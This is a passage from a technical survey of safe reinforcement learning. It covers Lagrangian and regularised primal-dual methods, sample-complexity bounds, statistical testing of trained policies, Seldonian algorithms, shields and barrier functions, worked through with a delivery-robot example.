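This fits with the damping that PID control provides. As long as the optimistic multiplier stays above zero, it is a PID controller whose proportional strength equals its step size. A designer who sets the proportional strength higher than the step size can damp the xy game by changing only the multiplier's update.

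With a deep network, the agent estimates gradients from samples, and successive batches contain different states. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and runs both networks on the same batch, so that the difference between their outputs comes from learning rather than from different states. On the Walker task, ReLOAD produced a kneeling walk that moved forward under the height limit. It also finished with a higher average score than the plain and PID versions on all five oscillating tasks. The score is the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the final policy was within the limit.

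### Regularisation

Another way to stop the circling is to alter the Lagrangian so that the balance point attracts both players. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add the term

τ(H(π) + λ²/2),

where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and τ sets the strength. The policy raises the Lagrangian, so the entropy term makes it more random. The multiplier lowers the Lagrangian, so the squared term pulls λ towards zero.

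In the corridor example, entropy alone stops the cycle. Without it, the robot's best response jumps from always-fast to always-slow at λ = 44.4. With an entropy weight of 1, the best response is to take the fast corridor with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(4 − 0.09λ))), which falls smoothly as λ rises. With the same step size of 100, λ climbs to 52.1 and stays there, and the robot takes the fast corridor one time in three.

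The squared term also pulls the multiplier λ toward zero, so λ settles only where the excess cost equals τλ. With τ = 0.0001 and λ near 44.4, the robot settles at about 0.0444 collisions per trip, slightly over its budget of 0.04. Ding and colleagues show that training against a slightly stricter budget can remove the violation. Here, the robot would train with a budget of 0.0356 and settle at 0.04.

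The regularised method's last policy provably comes within ε of the best reward and of the constraint limit after a number of updates that grows as 1/ε⁶. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many updates.

Their second method uses optimistic gradients for both players. In each round, the players take a trial step with the previous gradient, then use the gradient measured there for the real step. The distance to the set of solutions then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction every round, which is much faster in principle. But the fraction depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues warn that the constants behind it may be unbounded. The proof also requires that training can start in any state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

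Both methods assume that some policy stays under the budget by a positive margin, called the Slater constant ζ. For the robot, ζ is 0.03 because the always-slow policy has a cost of 0.01. Both methods also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy, so the proofs don't address the difficulty of exploring an unknown environment.

Ding and colleagues compared the two new methods with a standard primal-dual method and PID-Lagrangian on a small problem. The standard method's last policy broke the constraint, while the last policies of both new methods met it. PID-Lagrangian barely oscillated but earned far less reward than the best policy.

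### Counting every violation

In the corridor cycle, the undershoots exactly cancel the overshoots every three rounds. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They rule it out by counting only the overshoots, as cost regret does. In this cycle, the overshoots add up to 0.06 every three rounds and reach 60 after 3,000 rounds.

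If the total overshoot grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the algorithm never improves. Müller and colleagues proved the first guarantee of slower growth for a primal-dual method, using a version of the regularised updates that also learns the environment. Over K episodes, the total overshoot is at most of order K^0.93. The share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount therefore goes to zero, but halving the bound on that share takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes.

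The simulation results were better than the bound suggests. On random problems with five states and five actions, the plain method kept swinging across the limit for all 4,000 episodes, while regularisation damped the swings. Changing the plain method's learning rate changed the speed of the swings but not their size. The plain method also scored better on the measure that lets overshoots and undershoots cancel, so a researcher using that measure would have preferred the method that kept breaking the limit. Müller and colleagues chose the settings for these runs by hand because the settings in their theorem need many more episodes to show a benefit.

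*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already given an algorithm with a stronger bound, of order √K, but the 2024 paper describes that algorithm as too computationally inefficient.

### A safety margin that shrinks

A fixed safety margin reduces reward for as long as it remains in place. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, start with a large margin, when the agent has learned little, and shrink it during training. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, combines the shrinking margin with the regularised updates.

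In each episode, the overshoot is at most the learning error minus the margin, or zero if the margin is larger. Zuo and colleagues choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the error. Eventually the margin covers the error, and the total overshoot almost stops growing. They prove that the total is constant in the number of episodes T, up to logarithmic factors. The tradeoff is that the total reward shortfall grows as T^(5/6), compared with √T for some methods whose guarantees cover only the average policy.

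The margin shrinks as t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. If the robot's margin started at 0.03, it would be 0.015 after 64 episodes and still 0.003 after a million. At that point the robot could take the fast corridor on 30% of trips, for a reward of 7.20.

FlexDOME also has a last-iterate guarantee. With suitable fixed settings, after about (1/ε⁴) log(1/ε) rounds, the policy's reward is within order ε of the best and its violation is exactly zero.

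"Nearly constant" can still mean very large. Early on, the margin may be too big for any policy to satisfy, and the proof assumes the largest possible violation in each of those episodes. The length of this early period grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, which alone gives a factor of about two million for the five-step episodes in the experiments.

The experiments used 20 states, five actions and a single constraint. FlexDOME kept its violation near zero when the limit was noisy, while the two comparison methods oscillated. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 to make the algorithm less conservative, so these runs don't test the margin that the theorem requires.

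### Policies too large for a table

Most of these proofs apply to tables with a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update meant for one state also changes the policy in others.

Mondal and Aggarwal (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, analyse these more general policies. Their algorithm, PDR-ANPG, combines the two regularisers used by Ding and colleagues with an accelerated natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. If the policy class can represent everything the method needs, then after about 1/ε⁴ samples the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and misses the limit by at most ε.

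A real network is never a perfect fit, and a number called ε_bias measures the mismatch. According to Lu and colleagues, the 1/ε⁴ result requires ε_bias to be at most of order ε⁶. For an error ε of 0.1, that is one millionth, ignoring constants. Mondal and Aggarwal also give a faster rate of 1/ε² for imperfect classes, but it applies to errors smaller than ε_bias^(1/6), where that condition fails.

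Lu and colleagues list two more restrictions on the result. It handles only one constraint, and it assumes that the policy's Fisher information matrix is non-degenerate, which means that every possible change to the weights must noticeably change the action probabilities. They point out that this assumption fails even for log-linear policies, which choose actions using weighted sums of fixed features. It also fails for many neural networks. In a network with rectified linear units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

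Lu and colleagues don't make this assumption or require that training can start in every state. Their method makes one regularised policy update for each change in the multiplier. If the first policy is accurate enough, the number of updates grows as 1/ε^3.5. The proof covers several constraints, but only for tabular and log-linear policies.

| Last-iterate result | Growth in updates or samples | Main restrictions |
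|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | One constraint, known policy values |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | As above, any starting state possible, constants may be huge |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | Tables, tasks of fixed length, known policy values |
| Zuo and colleagues | (1/ε⁴) log(1/ε) | Tables, tasks of fixed length |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | 1/ε⁴ | One constraint, non-degenerate Fisher matrix, tiny ε_bias |
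| Lu and colleagues | 1/ε^3.5 | Tables or log-linear policies, accurate first policy |

These rates leave out constants that depend on the problem, so the table can't be used to tell which method would finish first on a given task. The theorems also tie the step size to the target error. In the regularised method of Ding and colleagues, the step size shrinks as ε⁴, which gives about 0.0001 for a target error of 0.1, but their experiment used a step size of 0.1.

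None of these theorems covers a deep network trained in the usual way, with redundant weights, a cost critic of unknown accuracy and a step size chosen by trial and error. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for ReLOAD. Their convergence proof requires a convex problem, which they have when the algorithm adjusts the state-action distribution directly. Training a deep network adjusts a policy instead, and the problem is no longer convex. Even in their two-state problem, some noise remained around the solution when they used a neural network, which they attribute to errors in estimating the policy's value.

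## How many trials it takes to learn a safe policy and to confirm it

Many convergence proofs for primal-dual methods bound the number of updates and assume that the algorithm knows each policy's reward and cost. A real agent has to estimate both from experience. Learning theory gives worst-case estimates of how many episodes this takes, and ordinary statistics can be used to calculate how many further trials are needed before trusting the learned policy.

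### Relaxed and strict feasibility

The task considered here has H steps per episode, with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, so each total lies between 0 and H. As before, the returned policy's reward must be within ε of the best possible. Its cost may exceed the budget by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but must stay within the budget under strict feasibility. The reward and cost conditions must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

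Strict feasibility is easy if reward doesn't matter, because the robot can always take the slow corridor. Getting close to the best reward without exceeding the budget is harder, and how much harder depends on the Slater constant ζ, the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. If the owner cut the delivery robot's budget from 0.04 to 0.011, ζ would fall from 0.03 to 0.001. The robot could then take the fast corridor on at most one trip in 90, and a tiny error in its estimate of either corridor's collision rate would put it over budget.

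### How many episodes learning takes

Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that learns online, meaning that the agent has to reach each state by acting its way there. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and runs a primal-dual method on the resulting model. To encourage exploration, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost of actions that the agent has rarely tried. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs about

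- SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility,
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility.

The strict bound is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 400 when an episode has 20 steps (H) and the Slater constant (ζ) is 1. With 20 states, five actions and ε = 1 as well, the formulas give 800,000 episodes for relaxed feasibility and 320 million for strict. The formulas leave out constants that may be large, so these figures aren't forecasts. Halving ε multiplies both bounds by four, and halving ζ does the same to the strict bound alone. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the relaxed bound by 8 and the strict bound by 32.

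*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) had already shown the same pattern for an easier problem. It assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the designer chooses, so the agent doesn't need to explore. Its tasks are discounted, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. It counts single simulated steps, while Liu and colleagues count whole episodes. Liu and colleagues also let the environment behave differently at each of the H steps, which leaves H times as much to learn.

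High confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. In the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues, the chance of failure, δ, appears only inside a logarithm, so cutting it from one in 20 to one in a million raises the number of samples by less than a factor of five.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For relaxed feasibility, the bound of Liu and colleagues matches an earlier lower bound for tasks with no constraint, so when a small violation is allowed, the constraint adds almost nothing to the number of samples needed. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of tasks that differ in a single transition probability. An algorithm has to distinguish these tasks to determine whether a high-reward policy is within the limit, and they prove that this takes about as many samples as their own algorithm uses. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to online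 learning. Any online algorithm can be run on a simulator, so one that needed fewer samples than the simulator bound would contradict that bound.

Both papers return a mixture of the policies held during training, so even the strict guarantee doesn't cover the last policy on its own.

### Training against a tighter budget

To achieve strict feasibility, Liu and colleagues train against a lower budget, d − Δ. The agent can then underestimate its cost by up to Δ and still stay within the real budget.

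A mixture argument shows how much reward this can lose. Run the safest policy on a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy on the rest. If the best policy uses its whole budget, the average cost is

(1 − Δ/ζ)d + (Δ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − Δ,

which fits the lower budget. Each episode given to the safest policy loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is at most (Δ/ζ)H. Liu and colleagues set Δ = ζε/(2H), which caps the loss at ε/2 and leaves the other half of the permitted error for mistakes in estimation.

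The same choice accounts for the extra episodes, because the agent now has to estimate cost to within about ζε/(2H) instead of ε. Replacing ε with this smaller error in SAH³/ε² gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which matches the strict bound apart from the factor of 4. In the 20-step example, Δ is only 0.025, so the agent gives up little reward. Most of the episodes are needed to estimate a total cost, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20, to within 0.025.

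Lowering the robot's budget from 0.04 to 0.03 makes Δ/ζ = 1/3. The robot would then follow the always-slow policy a third of the time and its original policy otherwise. It would take the fast corridor on two trips in nine instead of one in three, and its reward would fall from 7.33 to 6.89.

For relaxed feasibility, Liu and colleagues make the opposite adjustment and train against a budget of d + ε/2. This guarantees some room below the limit even if ζ is tiny, so ζ doesn't appear in the relaxed bound. For strict feasibility, the algorithm needs a value for ζ to set Δ. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of two, using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) more samples.

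*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends these results to tasks with m constraints. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) extends them to tasks with too many states to list, provided that rewards, costs and transitions are all weighted sums of k known features.

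| Setting | Unit | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Generative model | Simulated steps | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Generative model, m constraints | Simulated steps | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Generative model, k features | Simulated steps | k²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | k²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |

Three constraints require three times as many samples as one under relaxed feasibility and 27 times as many under strict feasibility, though a better algorithm might need fewer. The feature-based bounds don't depend on the number of states, but they don't apply directly to deep networks, which learn their own features. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers tasks scored by long-run average reward. It also tightens the budget in proportion to εζ, and its bound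 for strict feasibility again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

### Testing a finished policy

Testing a finished policy directly requires no knowledge of how training worked. Suppose the robot keeps its policy fixed and makes n trips without a collision. If its true collision rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.04, the owner needs a run so long that a robot with a rate of 0.04 would complete it at most 5% of the time:

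0.96^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 = 73.4

The owner therefore needs 74 trips, and would need 2,995 if the limit were 0.001. *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 3/n as the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The exact bound is a little lower for small n, at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

Safe policies often fail such a test. The always-slow robot has a collision rate of 0.01, a quarter of the limit, but gets through 74 trips without a collision only 48% of the time. A policy this safe is more likely to pass if the owner runs more trips and allows a few collisions. The table shows the shortest tests that give 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 0.04.

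| Collisions allowed | Trips needed | Pass rate if true rate is 0.01 | Pass rate if true rate is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 48% | 22% |
| 1 | 117 | 67% | 32% |
| 3 | 192 | 87% | 46% |
| 5 | 261 | 95% | 58% |

The one-in-three policy, which earns the most within the budget, fails each of these tests about 95% of the time. Its collision rate is exactly the budget of 0.04, and no test can reliably pass a policy at that rate while failing one just above it. A designer who wants a policy to pass must therefore train it to stay well below the budget. A robot with a collision rate of 0.02 earns 6.44 per trip instead of 7.33.

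The calculation assumes the trips are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. If the robot makes all 74 trips on one quiet Sunday, the owner learns much less than the formula suggests and learns nothing about how the robot behaves in a crowd.

### Testing an average cost

On a single trip the robot's cost is 0 or 1, so its expected cost equals its probability of collision. In longer tasks the total cost can take many values, and a test that counts failures no longer measures the expected cost. One alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any bounded quantity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

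sample average + R√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the number of episodes and R is the range of possible totals. The inequality takes no account of how rare harm is, so it needs more data. If the robot collided on 1% of its test trips, this bound would need 1,665 trips to bring the upper limit down to 0.04.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 policies in Safety-Gymnasium, one with each of four algorithms on each of three tasks, and applied both kinds of test to them. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and counted an episode as a failure if the agent didn't complete the task or its total cost exceeded 100. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

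All six policies trained without a constraint failed, with costs above 100 in 11% to almost 100% of episodes. The other six were trained using Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, with an average cost limit of 25.

| Task | Algorithm | Episodes with cost over 100 | All failures | Upper bound on failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
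| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

Three of the four failing policies would have passed if only safety had counted. The exception is PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant task. Its cost exceeded 100 in 79.7% of episodes, so its average cost must have been above 79, more than three times its training limit. Because each combination was trained only once, these results can't show how often either algorithm produces a safe policy.

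A policy can also pass this test while exceeding its original budget. On the Ant task, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost never went above 100 in a single episode, but its average cost was 29.7, over the limit of 25. The Hoeffding upper bound on that average was 44.7, which is 15 higher even after 10,000 episodes, because an episode's cost could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

### Picking the policy that got lucky

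Designers often save many policies during training, test them all and deploy one that passes. Suppose 20 saved policies all have a collision rate of exactly 0.04, and each makes its own 74 test trips. Each has a 4.9% chance of avoiding collisions, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 0.63.

Even if all 20 policies were over budget, at 0.05, one would pass with probability 0.37. Repeating the test on one borderline policy until it passes causes the same problem.

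One remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the 20 policies would have to pass at an error level of 0.25% instead of 5%. Each policy would then need 147 trips without a collision, or 2,940 trips in total, and the always-slow robot would pass only 23% of the time. GS and colleagues used this correction because they also tested each policy under several levels of noise. TRPO-Lagrangian failed on the Car task only because of the correction. Without it, the upper bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

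Using fresh test data usually takes fewer trips. The designer uses the original 74 trips per policy only to choose a candidate, then tests that candidate on 74 new trips, for a total of 1,554. A policy at the limit has only a 4.9% chance of passing the new test, however lucky it was in the earlier trips. But if the candidate fails and the designer tests another one on the same new trips, those trips no longer count as fresh data.

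### Algorithms that can return no solution

Seldonian algorithms build this kind of test into learning. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They require

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures harm, with positive values meaning too much. For the robot, g would be the expected cost minus the budget.

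*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual structure:

1. Split the data into a selection set and a safety set.
2. Use the selection set to find a promising candidate.
3. Use the safety set to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's harm.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

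Thomas and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test as ways to calculate such bounds. The t-test usually needs less data, but it treats the sample average as roughly normally distributed, so its guarantee is only approximate.

A Seldonian algorithm was tested on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A policy set the dose before each meal, and it counted as harmful if it caused more hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar) than the current treatment. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed harmful policies, although its reward function penalised hypoglycemia. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it improved on the current treatment with three to six months of data. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 200 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

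The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy across all its runs, including those that return nothing, so a large share of the policies it returns can still be unsafe. If every candidate has a collision rate of 0.05, the 74-trip test rejects about 98% of them and the algorithm meets its 95% guarantee, yet every policy it returns exceeds the collision budget. To judge a policy that has passed, a developer also needs to know how often the search produces safe candidates.

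*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that another algorithm has trained.

### Extending a safety test to a new policy

A test of one policy normally gives no guarantee for another. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, found a way to carry some of the guarantee over. They start with a base policy, test it, and obtain an upper bound ε_base on its probability of breaking a safety rule during an episode. They then allow a new policy to differ from it only within a fixed ratio:

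π_new(a|s) ≤ α π_base(a|s) for every state and action.

The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, and the new policy's action probability at each step is at most α times the baseline's. Over T steps, every unsafe sequence becomes at most α^T times as likely, so the new policy breaks the safety rule with probability at most ε_base α^T.

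Suppose tests show that a robot taking the fast corridor on 10% of trips has a collision rate of at most 0.019. Each trip involves one choice, so T = 1, and a collision budget of 0.04 allows α = 2.1. The new policy could then take the fast corridor on 21% of trips. Its real collision rate would be 0.029, which is below the budget, so the bound is cautious even for one step. A policy that always takes the slow corridor would be useless as a base policy because it gives the fast corridor zero probability, and any multiple of zero is zero.

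The method doesn't need a model of the environment, but it assumes that starting conditions and transitions stay as they were in the tests. It can also adapt a policy that someone else has trained, by replacing the policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest ones that respect the ratio.

Cloete and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 episodes gave ε_base = 0.009, with a one-in-ten-million chance that the test data were misleading. With episodes of up to 21 steps, the bound reached 0.1 at α = 1.12 and became useless near α = 1.25. At α = 1.12, the average time to reach the goal fell by about 2%, from 14.0 steps to 13.7.

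Longer tasks require an even smaller α. To keep the same bound of 0.1 over 100 steps, α could be at most about 1.02. Cloete and colleagues had already cut the robot's control frequency tenfold to keep episodes short.

The new policies were much safer in practice than the bound implied. Direct tests of 1,000 episodes gave upper limits of about 0.025 throughout the range where the advance bound rose from 0.009 to 1. For a policy trained with the ratio limit, the tested limit was still 0.025 at α = 100, and the average time fell to 12.0 steps. A policy trained without regard for the hazard and restricted only afterwards reached 11.3 steps at α = 100, but broke the safety rule far more often. Direct testing therefore allows much larger improvements than the advance bound, but it requires running the new policy before knowing whether it is safe.

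## What must be known in advance, and where failures must be affordable

The delivery robot can train for end-of-training safety without a model of how collisions happen or a safe policy to start from. That is the only sense in which such a method requires no domain knowledge, because someone still has to supply a signal that records the harm, a budget that at least one policy can meet, and a place to train where the robot's failures are acceptable.

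### What an end-of-training method assumes

The cost signal has to record the harm that matters. Suppose the robot's bumper sensor misses half of all collisions. The measured cost is then 0.005 + 0.045p instead of 0.01 + 0.09p, where p is the probability of taking the fast corridor. Training raises p to 0.78, where the measured cost reaches the budget of 0.04. The robot then earns 9.11 per trip and has 0.08 collisions per trip, twice the permitted number. Nothing in the training record looks wrong, and a test of the finished policy with the same sensor would also miss half the collisions.

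The budget has to be achievable. If the owner asked for 0.005 collisions per trip, even the always-slow policy would be over budget, at 0.01. With a step size of 100, the multiplier λ would rise by at least 0.5 in every round. The robot would end up always taking the slow corridor, but a standard primal-dual method would never report that the budget was impossible. A multiplier that keeps rising after the policy has stopped changing is a warning sign that the budget can't be met. Many proofs for primal-dual methods make a slightly stronger assumption than achievability, that the Slater constant ζ is positive.

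Finally, violations during training have to be tolerable, because the method learns what is dangerous by doing it.

### What safety throughout training adds

Zhao and colleagues conclude that every theoretical guarantee they survey requires assumptions about the environment or some other prior knowledge.

Barrier functions show why. A barrier function, h(s), is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. Before each action, a controller checks that

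h(next state) ≥ (1 − β) h(current state),

where β is between 0 and 1. If the proposed action fails the check, the controller substitutes the closest action that passes. Let h be the robot's distance from a wall, and let β = 0.2. At 2 metres from the wall, the robot may move at most 0.4 metres closer in one step, and at 1 metre at most 0.2 metres. It slows down as it approaches and never touches the wall. But the controller has to predict the next state, so it needs to know how the robot responds to each command. If the floor is wet and the robot slides further than predicted, an action can pass the check and still cause a collision.

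Other methods need different kinds of knowledge. The table compares them with end-of-training methods, drawing mainly on the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | Needed before training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-training, primal-dual | Cost signal and achievable budget | Failures during training |
| Barrier function | Equations for how actions change the state | Rarely available outside controlled settings |
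| One-step simulation of each action | Accurate simulator of the real system | Building the simulator can be costly or risky |
| Shield | Simplified model that covers everything the environment might do | An omission removes the guarantee |
| Safe-region expansion | Safe first policy and a limit on how sharply the environment's behaviour changes | The limit is hard to verify |
| Safety layer learned from data | Recorded transitions | The guarantee depends on the learned model |

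The training-time methods need a definition of harm as well, so their demands come on top of the cost signal.

Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees but hold for fewer systems. Zhao and colleagues note that knowing the exact dynamics makes a proof straightforward for a specific, limited system, but that theory is hard to derive for a humanoid or snake-like robot. Recorded data is easier to get, but it usually supports only a probabilistic guarantee, and the amount needed can grow quickly with the number of state dimensions. One method in the survey achieves zero violations by sampling the state space on a grid. With ten grid points per dimension, it needs a thousand points for three dimensions and ten billion for ten.

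### A shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank, trying to use as little heating energy as possible. The exact relationship between energy use and water level is unknown, so the agent has to learn it.

The engineers do know the minimum and maximum flow rates. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

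The algorithm that builds the shield treats the problem as a game. The shield picks the valve's position, and an opponent picks any flow within the known limits. The algorithm looks for the states from which the shield can always avoid failure, whatever the opponent does. One way to find them is to work backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
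3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The shield then permits an action only if every possible result is an unmarked state.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, most of them safe. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so a level of 94 could rise to 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. Between those levels, the agent can experiment freely.

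Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action would be dangerous in some environment consistent with the model. The guarantee therefore depends on the model being broad enough. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 and flood the room. If the model is too broad, however, the shield would block safe actions.

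Every corridor carries some risk of a collision, so this shield, which blocks any action that could lead to one, would block every trip. Later shields allow a limited probability of failure instead.

### Expanding a safe region

Another approach starts with a small set of behaviour known to be safe and uses measurements to enlarge it. Suppose the robot must always be able to stop within 1 metre. Its stopping distance is known to be 0.125 metres at 0.5 metres per second, but isn't known at every speed. Its designer also supplies a Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the stopping distance can change with speed. In this case, each extra metre per second adds at most 2 metres.

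The robot has 0.875 metres to spare, so it can safely go faster by 0.875/2 = 0.44 metres per second. It tries 0.94 metres per second and measures a stopping distance of 0.44 metres. That leaves 0.56 metres to spare, so 1.22 metres per second is safe to try. Further measurements allow 1.35 and then 1.39. If the true stopping distance is half the square of the speed, the robot approaches the highest safe speed, 1.41, without ever exceeding it.

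A wrong limit can cause a failure at the first step. If the designer had supplied a limit of 0.5 instead of 2, the robot would have treated 2.25 metres per second as safe but would have needed 2.5 metres to stop.

A 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey, applies this idea to whole policies. It needs a safe initial policy and an energy-like function of the state, called a Lyapunov function. For a balancing pole, this could be a number that grows as the pole tips further. If the policy always reduces the number, the pole can't leave the region where the number is below a given level. Each round has three steps:

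1. Find the largest such region in which the current policy always reduces the number, allowing for uncertainty about the dynamics.
2. Within that region, steer to the state and action about which the model is most uncertain, and measure what happens.
3. Update the model and improve the policy.

More measurements reduce the uncertainty, so the region can grow. In a simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pole without ever letting it fall. Zhao and colleagues point out that a suitable Lyapunov function is hard to find, and that old measurements can make the model inaccurate if the system changes. Wendl and colleagues note that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

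### Getting by with less prior knowledge

SOOPER, a 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues, replaces the Lyapunov function with a cautious backup policy, which takes over when a pessimistic cost forecast reaches the budget. A designer can train the backup in an imperfect simulator or from recorded data. The agent also practises in a learned model, where it can try dangerous actions safely. Each practice episode ends if the backup would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the backup would have earned. This encourages the agent to find policies that earn more than the backup without triggering it.

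The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states and actions where its model is uncertain. Earlier methods often enlarged the safe region in a separate phase, during which the agent could perform badly at its task. The bonus lets SOOPER enlarge the safe region while it works on the task. As the model improves, the forecasts become less pessimistic, and the backup takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car earned about twice the backup's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. The safety theorem assumes known Lipschitz constants and reliable estimates of the model's error, which they could not check in the experiment. The version they ran estimates the model's error from the disagreement among several neural networks.

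Shields have also come to require less prior knowledge. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions to calculate a range for each unknown transition probability that contains the true value with high confidence. Their shield tracks the agent's remaining allowance for probability of failure and permits any random choice of actions that stays within it, even if every transition probability takes the worst value in its range. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe across all these ranges.

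The shield would limit how often the corridor robot takes the fast corridor. The next table assumes that each observed collision rate equals the true rate, and uses exact binomial upper limits that hold jointly for both corridors with 95% confidence.

| Recorded trips in each corridor | Upper limit, fast | Upper limit, slow | Largest permitted share of fast trips | Expected collisions in the data |
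|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.176 | 0.054 | None | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.018 | 21% | 110 |
| 10,000 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 30% | 1,100 |

With 100 trips in each corridor, the shield can't certify even the always-slow policy. With more data, the permitted share approaches the true optimum of one trip in three.

Using the observed rates directly would be less cautious but unsafe. A robot has a 37% chance of making 100 slow trips without a collision, which would give an observed risk of zero for the slow corridor. A shield that used this estimate would allow the fast corridor on 40% of trips, and the robot would average 0.046 collisions per trip overall. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built from such single estimates were sometimes unsafe, while their own shields stayed safe and allowed higher rewards as the data grew.

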